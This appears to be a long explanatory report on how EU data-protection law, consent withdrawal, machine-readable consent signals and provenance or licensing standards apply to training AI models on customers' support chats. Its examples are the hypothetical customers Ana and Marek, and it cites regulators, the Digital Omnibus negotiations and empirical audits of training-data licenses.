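How far these rights extend to models also depends on anonymization. Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood, for every person in the training data, both of someone extracting that person's data from the model itself and of someone obtaining it from the model's answers, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and must account for leaks and unintended reuse.

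Some models fail at once because their purpose is to provide personal data. The EDPB's example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to mimic it. The board expects a thorough evaluation of other models by default. If the broadband company adds a filter to stop its chatbot from repeating customers' addresses, an address is less likely to appear in an answer, but it remains in the parameters for anyone who obtains a copy of the model. Measures taken during training can reduce both the likelihood that an address appears in an answer and the likelihood that someone extracts it from the parameters. One such measure is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result.

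The company would also have to test the model against known attacks, such as membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Passing these tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried. A model that only employees can use may need less testing than one that anybody can download. If an authority cannot confirm from the documentation that the measures worked, it can find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The burden of proof therefore falls on the company, not on Ana, who cannot inspect the parameters.

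### Models trained on unlawfully processed data

Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) what happens to a model whose developer had no legal basis for training it. The board answered with three scenarios.

In the simplest case, the model still contains personal data and the developer runs it itself, as Ana's company does. If an authority orders the company to delete the data it processed unlawfully, the company cannot keep using those data in the model. Without such an order, how the unlawful training affects the model's later use depends on the circumstances, including whether training and operation serve separate purposes. If the company relies on legitimate interests to run the model, the unlawful training counts against it when an authority weighs those interests against Ana's.

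Suppose the company sells the model, with personal data still in it, to a rival. An authority should examine both companies. The rival should have checked where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court had already found an infringement, and the check should have been more thorough if the risk to the people concerned was greater. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law. The EDPB would consider that declaration but not treat it as conclusive. The seller may also have to notify the rival of any erasure under Article 19 of the GDPR.

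If the company instead anonymizes the model before anyone uses it, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the unlawful training should not affect its operation. What customers later type into the chat is still personal data, but the company can process it lawfully despite the earlier breach. A company that has trained on data without permission therefore has a strong reason to anonymize its model. The authority could still take action over the training, and the EDPB warns that merely asserting anonymity is not enough.

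For such breaches, authorities can impose a fine or a temporary limit on processing, or order the company to erase the part of the dataset it processed unlawfully. If that is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, as US regulators have done in several cases. Any such order must be proportionate. Authorities may consider the risk to individuals, the gravity of the breach, the amount of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider whether a less drastic remedy, such as retraining, would be enough. One customer's chat among two hundred thousand would rarely justify destroying a model, but the case would be much stronger if the faulty export had ignored forty thousand refusals.

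### Marek's case

All three scenarios in the opinion begin with unlawful training, so they do not cover Marek's case. The board was answering a narrower question than what withdrawal does to a model, though lawyers sometimes cite the opinion as if it settled that. The table shows how the rules apply to both customers.

| | Ana refused before training | Marek withdrew after training |
|---|---|---|
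| Training run | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Row in the training file | Erase, unless an exception applies | Erase, unless another legal basis or an exception applies |
| Model that still contains personal data | An authority may order erasure if proportionate | Keeping and using his data needs a legal basis; the EDPB's scenarios do not cover the case |
| Anonymous model | The GDPR does not cover its operation, but an authority can act against the training | The GDPR does not cover its operation |

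The model that still contains Marek's data is the uncertain case. The reasoning about his embedding should apply here too, because the company is still storing his personal data, his consent has ended, and he can ask for erasure. Whether the company must then retrain the model is disputed. An authority would also find it harder to justify a severe order against a company that had followed the rules, since the gravity of the breach is one factor in its decision. However, refusing to act on Marek's request could itself be a breach.

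### Consent that nobody can take back

One argument would put Marek in the same position as Ana. Nicosia, a data protection consultant, describes an employee who let her employer use her photograph in its marketing and later withdrew her consent. The employer removed the photograph from its online channels within 24 hours but had already distributed thousands of printed brochures abroad. Nicosia thinks the consent itself may be invalid if the employer knew from the start that withdrawal would be largely ineffective. Under the GDPR, easy withdrawal is part of valid consent, and the erasure ground in Article 17(1)(b) is based on the assumption that withdrawal has real consequences for the processing.

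Fine-tuning resembles Nicosia's brochure example in one respect. A company that asks Marek for permission to train usually knows it has no practical way to remove one customer from the finished model. If that makes his consent invalid, the training was unlawful because it never had a legal basis, and the authority has the same powers as in Ana's case.

Article 7(3) is an obstacle to this argument because it keeps past processing lawful after consent is withdrawn. Some effects of consent therefore outlast it, and a company could say that a trained model is one of them. The comparison with brochures is also imperfect, because the company still controls its model and could honor a withdrawal by retraining or deleting it, though this would be costly. According to Nicosia, no EDPB guidance or regulator's decision addresses the argument directly.

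Accepting the argument could also leave people with less control. Nicosia suggests that controllers who cannot honor withdrawal should consider relying on legitimate interests, which at least "does not promise something the controller cannot deliver". Marek would then lose his unconditional right to withdraw and have only a right to object, which the company can override if it has compelling grounds. If the company keeps relying on consent, it should tell him before he agrees that withdrawing would stop future training but leave the existing model unchanged. That would be more honest, but he still could not remove his data from the model.

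### Purpose limits for the model itself

Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Hannah Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, propose regulating the use of trained models as well as the use of training data. They made the proposal in *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024) and developed it in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025). They point out that a trained model often consists of anonymous data even when the training data were personal. The model's owner can then reuse it freely, for example to score insurance risks or screen job applicants, even though the people in the training data agreed to a quite different use.

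Under their proposal, anyone who trains a model would have to define its purpose and use it only for that purpose. A support model trained on Ana's and Marek's chats could answer customers but could not rate job applicants, even if it were fully anonymous. The rule would also protect the applicants. They may never have been customers, so nobody would have asked for their consent, and the model could harm them without containing data about them. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier see this as a problem of power between data companies and society that individual rights over data cannot solve.

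The proposal fits a model built for one task, such as detecting depression from patients' voices, much better than a general-purpose chatbot. A chatbot's developer could state a broad purpose like "answering questions", which would exclude almost nothing, or a narrow one, which would prevent most of the uses that make the model valuable. The limits would also be hard to enforce once people had downloaded copies of a model. Unless regulators could approve new purposes, a strict rule would block some reuse that nearly everyone would welcome, such as adapting a model that detects one disease to detect another.

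Defenders of the present law can add that the AI Act already ties many duties to a system's intended purpose. A company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, for example by using it to screen job applicants, takes on the duties of a provider. But those duties, such as risk management and human oversight, do not depend on what the people in the training data had agreed to. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to close that gap. Their rule would still do little for Marek's withdrawal, because it limits how a model is used without removing anyone from it.

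### The Omnibus article on AI

The proposed Digital Omnibus could make consent to training much less common. The Commission's version added an Article 88c to the GDPR on the development and operation of AI. It applies where processing is "necessary for the interests of the controller", as quoted in SealMetrics' *AI Act amendments*, and lets the controller rely on legitimate interests "where appropriate". A Council of the EU paper summarizes the safeguards, which include greater transparency and an unconditional right to object.

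The member states reversed their position on the article. They opposed it in a draft dated 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The draft of 21 May restored language on legitimate interests, as Tar and Newman reported in *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* (2026). The position agreed in October renumbers the article as 88bis and still lets developers rely on legitimate interests. According to KIberblick, it also applies safeguards and the right to object in Article 21 to all processing for AI, whatever the legal basis.

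In an earlier note, the presidency of the Council of the EU gave "legal certainty" for controllers as the reason. White reports that Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister for European affairs, said the package as a whole would cut compliance costs and make Europe more competitive. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), but KIberblick reports that Germany objected mainly to weak protection for trade secrets.

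The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), called the result "digital expropriation". It argues that the text assumes a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights, and would open up decades of chats and social media posts to almost any project with an AI component. It also says the added safeguards are empty because the articles they refer to already apply to all processing. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by European education unions, had urged governments to reject a leaked draft of the article because of what it would allow companies to do with students' and educators' data.

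noyb is right about the safeguards, and the change from the Commission's version is significant. An unconditional objection would have let Ana stop the training without giving reasons. Under Article 21, the company can refuse if it shows compelling grounds.

The claim that processing for AI would become lawful automatically is more doubtful. A company can rely on legitimate interests only if the interest is legitimate, the processing is necessary for it, and the person's own interests do not override it. KIberblick reads the new article as leaving the last condition in place. A legal basis does not satisfy the purpose test, so a company that wanted to train on old chats would also have to show that training was compatible with the reason it collected them. noyb's worry may still prove justified in practice if companies and regulators take the article as a sign that the balance of interests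 usually favors AI.

CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a think-tank report, criticizes the Commission's proposal for vague wording such as "where appropriate" and for leaving the "operation" of AI undefined. On a broad reading, operation would include running the classifier that labels Ana angry and the model that predicts she will cancel. The proposed article would then support producing inferences about individual customers as well as training models.

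The Council's text directly addresses the removal of sensitive data from models. It allows such data in a training set only if they are there incidentally, and a company that finds them must delete them. If deletion is technically impossible, KIberblick reports, the company must instead keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a draft from May also excused deletion that would take disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model. If Marek had mentioned an illness in a chat, the company could therefore be legally required to prevent its disclosure without having to remove it from the model.

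## Can a person's consent be written so that machines can read it?

A person's consent can be written so that machines can read it. Ana's refusal fits into a few lines that her company's export program could have checked before it copied her chats. Engineers have been designing formats for such choices since the 1990s. The early formats failed largely because nobody had to obey them. Most current formats cover the data a company collects much better than what the company makes from that data.

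### What a consent record must contain

A program can act on a consent record only if the record identifies the person, the organization, the data, the permitted purposes and operations (such as storing or sharing), and the end date. The record must also show how the person can revoke consent and whether they have done so. Without an identifier, nobody can find the data again after the person revokes consent.

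Two vocabularies from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, can express Ana's choice. The Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), the work of a W3C community group, supplies terms for purposes, operations and legal bases. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a formal W3C standard since 2018, supplies the structure of permissions, prohibitions and duties. In simplified notation, Ana's record might look like this:

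```
person        customer 4417          odrl:assigner
company       broadband company      odrl:assignee
data          support chats          odrl:target

PERMISSION    store, use             dpv:Store, dpv:Use
  purpose     customer care          dpv:CustomerCare
  basis       contract               dpv:Contract
  until       31 May 2027            odrl:dateTime

PROHIBITION   use                    dpv:Use
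  purpose     training AI models     company:TrainModels
  status      consent refused        dpv:ConsentRefused
  to change   account settings page
```

The company has used its own term for training, so a contractor could interpret the prohibition only if it knew what the company meant.

ISO/IEC TS 27560, a 2023 technical specification, sets out the record of consent that an organization keeps. The record includes the notice the person saw, the purposes, the retention period, the recipients, the method of withdrawal, and a history of events such as giving and withdrawing consent. The person can receive a copy, called a receipt. The specification doesn't impose a single vocabulary, so two companies that follow it may still be unable to read each other's records.

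IEEE 7012, also known as MyTerms, was published in January 2026. According to MyData (2026), which promotes the standard, the individual's software proposes terms, the company's software accepts or negotiates them, and both sides keep a signed copy. The default agreement, "Service Only", excludes third-party tracking and restates the company's duties on purpose limitation. Other agreements let people contribute data, including for AI training.

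Because the result is a contract, Ana could sue for breach without having to show that the GDPR applied. But a contract normally binds only those who sign it, and a retailer that bought her cancellation score would not have signed it. Her broadband company could also decline her terms.

### Browser signals

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a W3C standard from 2002, gave websites a machine-readable format for their privacy policies. A browser compared a site's policy with the user's preferences and could block the site's cookies. Few browsers used P3P, and Internet Explorer, the main one that did, relied on a short version of the policy that it did not check properly. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) reports errors in the short policies of 11,176 of the 33,139 websites examined. In place of a short policy, Google sent a sentence explaining that it was not a P3P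 policy, and Internet Explorer accepted Google's cookies. Browsers also could not detect when a correctly written policy was false.

Browsers began to offer Do Not Track in 2011. The user's browser sent a request not to be tracked with every page visit, and the site was supposed to comply. Advertisers, browser makers and privacy groups never agreed on what counted as tracking. In 2012, Microsoft decided to switch the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10, and advertisers objected that a default was not a user's choice. California law required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal but did not require them to honor it. The W3C closed its Do Not Track working group in 2019.

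Global Privacy Control (GPC), launched in 2020, is technically almost the same as Do Not Track. It is a single value that the browser sends to each site, asking the site not to sell or share the user's data. Unlike Do Not Track, it is legally binding in several American states. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle allegations by California that included failing to honor the signal. From January 2027, California will require browsers to offer such a setting.

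GPC is less useful in Europe, where websites generally need consent to store cookies whether or not they sell the data. Rijo's *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (2026) reports that a May 2026 study found the signal could reduce the number of consent banners but could not eliminate them unless the law changed. Ana also could not use GPC to refuse training, because a company that trains its own model on her chats is not selling them.

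### The advertising industry's consent string

European websites already exchange detailed consent records billions of times a day. IAB Europe, an advertising association, runs a framework in which a cookie banner encodes the visitor's choices as a string of characters. Each position in the underlying code records a yes or no for one purpose or one advertising company. The banner's software stores the string in the browser, and the website passes it to companies bidding to show the visitor an advertisement.

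In *IAB Europe* (2024), case C-604/22, the Court of Justice held that this string is itself personal data when someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as the visitor's IP address. IAB Europe could not make that link alone, but its members had to give it the necessary information on request. The Court also held that IAB Europe was jointly responsible with its members for recording the choices, though not automatically for what advertisers did with the data afterwards. In May 2025, a Brussels court annulled the Belgian regulator's decision on procedural grounds but confirmed its main findings and the €250,000 fine.

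The record of Ana's refusal is personal data for the same reason. Her company needs a legal basis for keeping the record and must include it when she asks for her data. The company should also be careful about deleting it, because if her refusal were erased along with her chats, the next export program would have no record to check when she opened a new chat.

### Coded consent in genomics

The best example of using coded consent to control access to data comes from genomics. The Data Use Ontology, a standard of the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, provides codes for the terms in participants' consent forms. One code allows general research, another allows only research on a named disease, and others exclude commercial users or set a time limit. A researcher describes the planned study in the same terms, and software can check it against the consent codes. A data access committee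 usually makes the final decision.

The codes work because the archive restricts access to its data and somebody checks each request, whereas a website has no comparable control. After a researcher downloads the archive's data, however, compliance depends on the access agreement, much as it does elsewhere.

### Preferences about AI training

Site owners have long used a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, which parts of a site to avoid. To refuse AI training, they normally have to list each AI company's crawler by name. The AI Preferences group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has been working on a better method for nearly two years.

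The group has adopted two drafts, but neither is a standard yet. One defines the categories of use; its latest version is Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026). The other explains how to attach a preference to content. Cooper reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that the group has nearly settled its definitions of AI training and search. It still disagrees about uses after training, such as a chatbot looking up a page to answer a question. An early proposal, Vaughan's *Vocabulary for Expressing Content Preferences for AI Training* (2025), also covered how long a company could keep the data.

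On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a simpler signal that is not among the adopted drafts. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* lets a site owner write a robots.txt rule with a token for a purpose, such as AI training, in place of a crawler's name. One rule covers every company that recognizes the token, and many crawlers can already parse it. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, but Cooper thinks it could become the standard in practice because the four companies have promised to support it by 2027.

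The companies will not all apply it the same way. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* limits the commitment to "foundational generative AI training". Google will also use the token to stop its Gemini models from drawing on a page to support their answers, according to Rijo's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (2026). Sites that now refuse Microsoft's AI uses through two older tags must switch to the new signal by 1 March 2027 or lose their opt-out.

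All of these signals express the choice of whoever runs the website. If Ana describes her broadband problems on a public forum, the forum's owner decides whether AI companies may train on her post. Her support chats are not on the public web, so robots.txt does not apply to them.

### Do collectors honor the signals?

In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for refusals in CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned image links used to train image models. They searched captions, metadata and the text inside images for copyright notices and found them on 1.22 million of 47.7 million English-language samples, which suggests about 122 million in the full collection. They also inspected 955 randomly chosen images by hand and found watermarks on 106. Finally, they read the terms of service of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images. About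 60 percent of the images from those domains came from sites whose terms forbid scraping, the automated copying of content.

These figures show how scattered the signals are. The three searches for copyright notices found largely different images, and the best watermark detector was wrong on about half of the images it flagged. Not all of the figures measure refusals of AI training, because a copyright notice asserts ownership and may not mention training, and the terms often belonged to a hosting service rather than the site that displayed the image.

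The robots.txt results are more relevant to withdrawal. Common Crawl, the web archive behind CommonPool, follows robots.txt, yet 313,920 images in the smaller sample came from sites that now block its crawler completely. Lee and colleagues suspect that the owners added the block after Common Crawl had archived their pages. The dataset still contains the links, and anyone downloading the images uses a different program, which the block doesn't cover. These owners are in much the same position as Marek, who withdrew after his company had used his chats.

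Some crawlers also ignore current signals. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that crawlers comply less as the rules get stricter, and that some malicious bots pose as crawlers with wider access.

### A test of scope and withdrawal

AI systems can accurately apply a clear consent record when given one. Ren's *Consent as Continuing Governance* (2026) tested chatbots from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and Moonshot AI with pictures of the researcher's own face. Each request came from a fictional company seeking to use the picture in a conference program or a skincare advertisement. Some prompts included a license record showing that the person had agreed, refused, agreed only to the other use, or withdrawn consent. The rest had no record, but some of these included a claim of verbal permission.

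In the main test, the prompt also contained a rule that any use needed valid permission for that purpose at that time. The chatbots approved all 60 permitted requests and none of the 300 others, which included 60 outside the agreed purpose and 60 after withdrawal. Without the rule, they wrote the advertising material in 12 of 75 runs that lacked valid permission. OpenAI's chatbot produced nine of the 12, each with a warning about the license. No chatbot wrote the material after a refusal or withdrawal.

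Ren then restored the rule and used a photograph and an AI-generated portrait made from it. With no license on record, the chatbots approved none of 29 requests. They approved 5 of 30 when the prompt added a provenance record, which described where the picture came from, and 8 of 30 when that record also named the company as the copyright holder. All 13 approvals involved the AI-generated portrait. Although the portrait was recognizably Ren, the chatbot's stated reason each time was that the picture did not show a real person.

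The pilot can't show how common the error is, because it covered one person's face, with three runs of each combination, and the chatbots read the records as plain text without having to verify them. The error still matters for derived data, because the chatbots applied a restriction to the photograph but not to the portrait. An explicit refusal prevented the error in all 30 runs.

### Which formats cover derived data?

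| Format | What it can express about derived data |
|---|---|
| DPV with ODRL | Has terms for derived and inferred data, and can forbid deriving anything or set a policy for the next user |
| ISO/IEC TS 27560 | Only what the organization chooses to list |
| IEEE 7012 | Whatever the two sides agree |
| Global Privacy Control | Nothing in the signal, but Californian law applies it to the sale of inferences |
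| Advertising consent string | Separate choices on creating profiles and on using them |
| Data Use Ontology | One code requires researchers to return derived data to the archive |
| IETF training preferences | Refuses one kind of derivation, training |

ODRL goes furthest. Ana's record could forbid the company to `derive` anything from her chats for training, and could require it to impose the same terms on anyone who received the chats. But ODRL doesn't provide the provenance record needed to trace an embedding back to Ana's chat, or the enforcement inside the pipeline needed to block the forbidden use.

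A consent format can be very simple if the law defines what it covers. GPC has a single value and no separate setting for inferences, but it still covers the sale of Ana's cancellation score in California because the state's definition of personal information includes inferences.

The training signals can keep a page out of future models but have no effect on a model that already exists. Hutiri and colleagues add that the problem gets worse when developers train later models on the existing model's synthetic output.

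### Article 88b of the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's proposal would have given machine-readable choices legal force across the EU. Article 88b, in the text published by the Council of the EU, would have required websites and apps to let people use automated means to give consent, refuse it and object to direct marketing, and to respect those choices. European standards bodies would have defined the signals. Websites would have had two years to comply and large browser makers four. Media services would have been exempt.

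The member states removed the article from their draft on 18 June 2026. Dachwitz (2026) attributes the removal to intensive lobbying in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*. On 10 September, 19 organizations, including consumer and digital rights groups, asked for its return, calling it the only simplification in the package that would benefit people. They pointed to Advanced Data Protection Control, a signal that, unlike GPC, can express consent to particular purposes and companies. Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that automated signals would also simplify compliance and improve the economics of businesses that depend on advertising, especially the media.

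The governments' agreed position of 21 October still strikes out Article 88b, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). It would instead require a website to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. The article remains only in the Commission's proposal, although Parliament could still restore it.

Restoring it would not help Ana much, because its title limits it to personal data in "terminal equipment", meaning devices such as her phone and laptop. It would cover the company's cookies but not the chats on the company's servers. For those chats, Article 21(5) of the GDPR already lets people object by automated means when they use online services, though the rule is little used. In 2023, a Berlin court held in a case against LinkedIn that even a Do Not Track signal could count as such an objection. There is no agreed signal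 yet for objecting to training on a customer's chats.

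## Do provenance records carry restrictions from one holder to the next?

A provenance record describes where data came from, what happened to them, and what terms apply to them. It can carry a restriction to the next holder, but most formats describe whole datasets and have no place to record one person's refusal. The terms they do record are often lost when data are used to train models and those models are built into applications.

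### The graph of Ana's chat

The World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a general standard for provenance, in 2013. PROV represents history as a graph with three kinds of node. An entity is a thing, such as a transcript or a model. An activity, such as an export or a training run, takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organization or program that bears some responsibility for what happened. Named links connect the nodes. Part of the graph for Ana's chat would look like this:

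```
transcript      wasAttributedTo     Ana
export          used                transcript
export          wasAssociatedWith   broadband company
training file   wasGeneratedBy      export
training file   wasDerivedFrom      transcript
fine-tuning     used                training file
tuned model     wasGeneratedBy      fine-tuning
tuned model     wasDerivedFrom      training file
small model     wasDerivedFrom      tuned model
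```

Following the `wasDerivedFrom` links from the small model leads to Ana's transcript in three steps. When she complains, the company can follow the same links in the other direction to list everything it needs to check. The graph also shows that the export program didn't read Ana's settings. If it had, another line would link the export to her consent record.

Software cannot infer all of these links. Under PROV, an activity can use one entity and produce another without the second being derived from the first, so someone has to state each derivation or program the pipeline to do so. This is easy for the training file because each row comes from one transcript. For the tuned model, the link records only that the file was used in training, not how much of Ana's chat remains in the parameters.

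PROV has no terms for consent or permission. The company could attach an ODRL policy to the transcript, but nothing in PROV would make that policy apply to the training file or the models. The company would need a separate rule for that.

### What the current standards record

Few organizations publish a full PROV graph. Most standards used for AI instead provide a form for describing a single dataset, model or file.

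The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, has issued provenance standards for datasets. They cover eight areas, including lineage, legal rights, intended use and restrictions, according to the Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*. One field gives the location of any consent documents. The standards organization OASIS Open is developing them into a formal standard and has released a first draft for comment, dated 7 May 2026, according to its *Data Provenance (DPS) TC*. It also plans tags for individual tables and columns. A column tag could bar every support chat from training, but it could not record that Ana refused and Marek agreed, because their chats are in the same column.

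Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons, is a format for describing machine learning datasets. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, began as formats for listing software components and now also cover datasets and models. C2PA, from a coalition of technology and media companies, attaches a signed history to a single image, video or other file.

| Standard | What it describes | Consent or permitted use | Link to earlier data |
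|---|---|---|---|
| PROV | Anything | No terms for either | `wasDerivedFrom` and related links |
| Data & Trust Alliance | Dataset | License, intended use, restrictions, location of consent documents | Source and lineage fields |
| Croissant | Dataset | License; an extension covers intended uses and sensitive personal data | Publishers can add PROV links |
| SPDX 3.0 | Software, dataset or model | License, a dataset's intended use, whether it contains sensitive personal data | A "trained on" link from model to dataset |
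| CycloneDX | Software, dataset or model | License, use cases, sensitivity of the data, who is responsible for them | A list of datasets in the model's entry |
| C2PA | One file | A companion specification can allow or refuse AI training | A list of files used to make this one |

None of these formats has a standard field for recording the choice of one person when the data covers many people. Neither does the Data Tags Suite, a schema for research data that Alter and colleagues designed to include consent and conditions of use. C2PA comes closest because it covers a single file, but a refusal of training normally expresses the wishes of whoever published a picture, not the person in it. Websites that strip metadata from uploaded files also remove the refusal.

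For personal consent, a link to a live record would work better than a copy. A copy made before Marek's withdrawal would still show his consent afterwards. The Alliance's field for consent documents could hold this link, but the next holder would need access to the record and a program to check it.

### How often terms survive

The best measurements of whether restrictions survive from one holder to the next concern licenses, the terms on which someone publishes a dataset, model or program. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked declared licenses through 232,270 chains. Each chain ran from a dataset on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets, to a model trained on it, and then to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub that used the model.

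In 91,067 of these chains, an item with no recognizable license led to a later item with a definite one. The researchers call this license laundering, because the later license suggests permissions that nobody may have granted. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular embedding model, has the permissive Apache 2.0 license. Nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no declared license, and three others have share-alike terms, which require anyone who publishes an adaptation to use the same terms. The researchers found the model in 1,656 applications.

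Restrictive terms rarely lasted to the end of a chain. Among the chains with a known license at every stage, share-alike terms began in 15,678 and reached the application in 739, or 4.7 percent. Only 4.2 percent of the AI-specific licenses that forbid uses such as surveillance passed from model to application. Permissive licenses survived 95.1 percent of the time, but this may largely reflect many developers' habit of choosing permissive licenses for their own software. An application's license can therefore match the dataset's even if nobody looked at the dataset.

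Jewitt and colleagues compared declared licenses, not the full legal texts, so they did not count breaches of law. It is disputed whether a model is legally an adaptation of its training data. If it isn't, a share-alike license may not bind the model's developer. Either way, someone who finds the application sees no sign that a restriction ever existed.

In February 2026, much the same group published an audit of copyright notices, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026). Permissive licenses allow almost any reuse, but anyone who passes the work on must keep the copyright notice and the license text. The audit found both in only 132 of 4,077 permissively licensed models. Applications that used those models kept the models' notices in 121 of 2,104 cases, or 5.75 percent. In a much smaller sample, 16 of 58 models kept the notice from a dataset.

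The search counted only near-exact copies of each notice. It also included any application whose code loads the model. An application that merely downloads a model when it runs may not be redistributing it, so some of the missing notices may not have been required.

The design of the two websites probably contributes to the loss. On GitHub, the license is usually a file inside the project, and 74.2 percent of the permissively licensed applications had both the license text and their own notice. On Hugging Face, the license is usually a line on the description page, which is easy to leave behind when copying the model.

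Both studies could follow only documented chains. Of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025, 7.1 percent declared their training data. Nobody knows whether terms carry over more or less often among the rest, because the public records do not show which datasets those models were trained on.

### Why a license is not consent

A license is only a rough proxy for personal consent. The rights holder who licenses a dataset is seldom the person the data describe, and usually offers everyone the same terms indefinitely. People consent individually, for particular purposes, and can withdraw their consent at any time. Creative Commons licenses, which are common for datasets, are irrevocable and do not license privacy rights. Ana's company could publish its support chats under the most permissive license and still not have Ana's permission.

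A license can also be broader than the consent behind it. UGAkan, a collection of recordings of Akan speakers, has an open license that allows reuse with attribution. But Muller, Roberts and colleagues (2026) report in *CANDOR* that the speakers' consent form limits use of the recordings to training a speech recognition model. A developer who read only the license might use the recordings to clone voices, which the speakers had not agreed to.

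Licenses are probably easier to preserve than consents, since one standard term covers a whole dataset and rarely changes. If developers on public platforms lose even licenses, thousands of individual consents that can change at any time would probably be lost more often. The audits are weaker evidence about data that stay inside one company, because the company controls its own pipeline and has legal duties to the people concerned. They are more relevant to the public models that Ana's company might build on.

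### What data agreements say about models

A contract between named parties can be more specific than a public license. CANDOR combines 61 collections of speech in 17 languages for research on dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by neurological injury or disease. Most of the licenses and agreements covering these collections do not mention trained models, and the rest differ widely.

The agreement for the largest collection, which supplies 1,236 of the 2,057 speakers with dysarthria, treats a trained model as "Results" rather than "Data", as long as it includes no more than a minimal portion of the recordings. The agreement encourages researchers to publish Results and lets them use Results commercially, even after the agreement ends. Another institution's agreement extends its prohibition to "any derived data", a term broad enough to cover a model. Muller and colleagues exclude data under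 such terms from any model they release unless they get written permission.

A model that has memorized the recordings well enough to reproduce them might no longer qualify for the exception for Results, so the project requires a test for extraction before any release. The project has not yet released a model.

CANDOR applies the strictest terms among all the sources to recordings and to derivatives that preserve them. It compares the terms separately for redistribution, commercial use, derivative works, storage and retention. If one source bars commercial use and another bars cloud storage, anything made from both is subject to both limits.

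This rule failed once, because the project had originally left derivative works off the list. Its pipeline generated synthetic Portuguese speech using voices taken mostly from a collection whose license forbids sharing adaptations. This speech made up all but 34 of the Portuguese model's 18,273 training utterances. The project did not breach the license, since it never shared the speech, but its own stricter rule should have stopped it from making the speech at all.

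The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which gives approved researchers access to sensitive genomic data, treats models more strictly. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies generative models trained on these data, including their parameters, as "Data Derivatives". Researchers may train such a model if NIH approves the use, but they may share it only with collaborators who also have approval. They may not keep it after the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project.

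The notice's stated reason is the risk of disclosing the genomic data, and its limits apply until NIH issues further guidance. Two months later, in *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), NIH asked researchers how they could share such models without leaking data. In December, NIH (2025) proposed a policy that deals mainly with which kinds of data need controlled access.

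A researcher could therefore be allowed to publish a model under one agreement but required to delete a similar one under another. NIH's rule is easier to apply because nobody has to measure how much a model has memorized, but it keeps harmless models from other researchers. Treating models as Results makes them easier to share, but people who later download a published model have not signed the original agreement.

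Even agreements designed around contributors' consent may not cover what happens to a model after training. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a data trust that the Serpentine, a London gallery, set up with 15 British choirs. The choirs consented to training on their recordings but do not decide who may adapt the resulting model or what happens to it after the exhibition.

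Contracts can at least require recipients to keep up with later changes, which an ordinary license does not provide for. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), the CNIL recommends that a dataset's license require anyone who reuses the data to apply later objections, corrections and erasures.

### Models in the dark

Many models reach people who have no contract with the original developer. Some of these models are untraceable derivatives, which Grasshoff and colleagues call "models in the dark".

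Suppose Ana's company published its fine-tuned model, a software firm adapted the model for hotels, and a hotel chain merged that version with another model. If the original contained details about Ana, both later models might contain them too. A guest who saw Ana's details in a reply would probably tell the hotel chain, which would not know where they came from. Even if the chain removed them from its own model, they could remain in the two earlier models.

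Ana's company could try to remove her data and send everyone a corrected model. This is simplest if the company runs the model as an online service, since it has only its own copy to replace. If it has given copies to known customers, it can send them the new version, and the CNIL suggests requiring them by contract to use only a regularly updated version. But a large model takes up many gigabytes, and Grasshoff and colleagues know of no established way to make these updates smaller. If anyone can download the model, the company could build in an update mechanism, as software makers do, but it could do little to make people use it.

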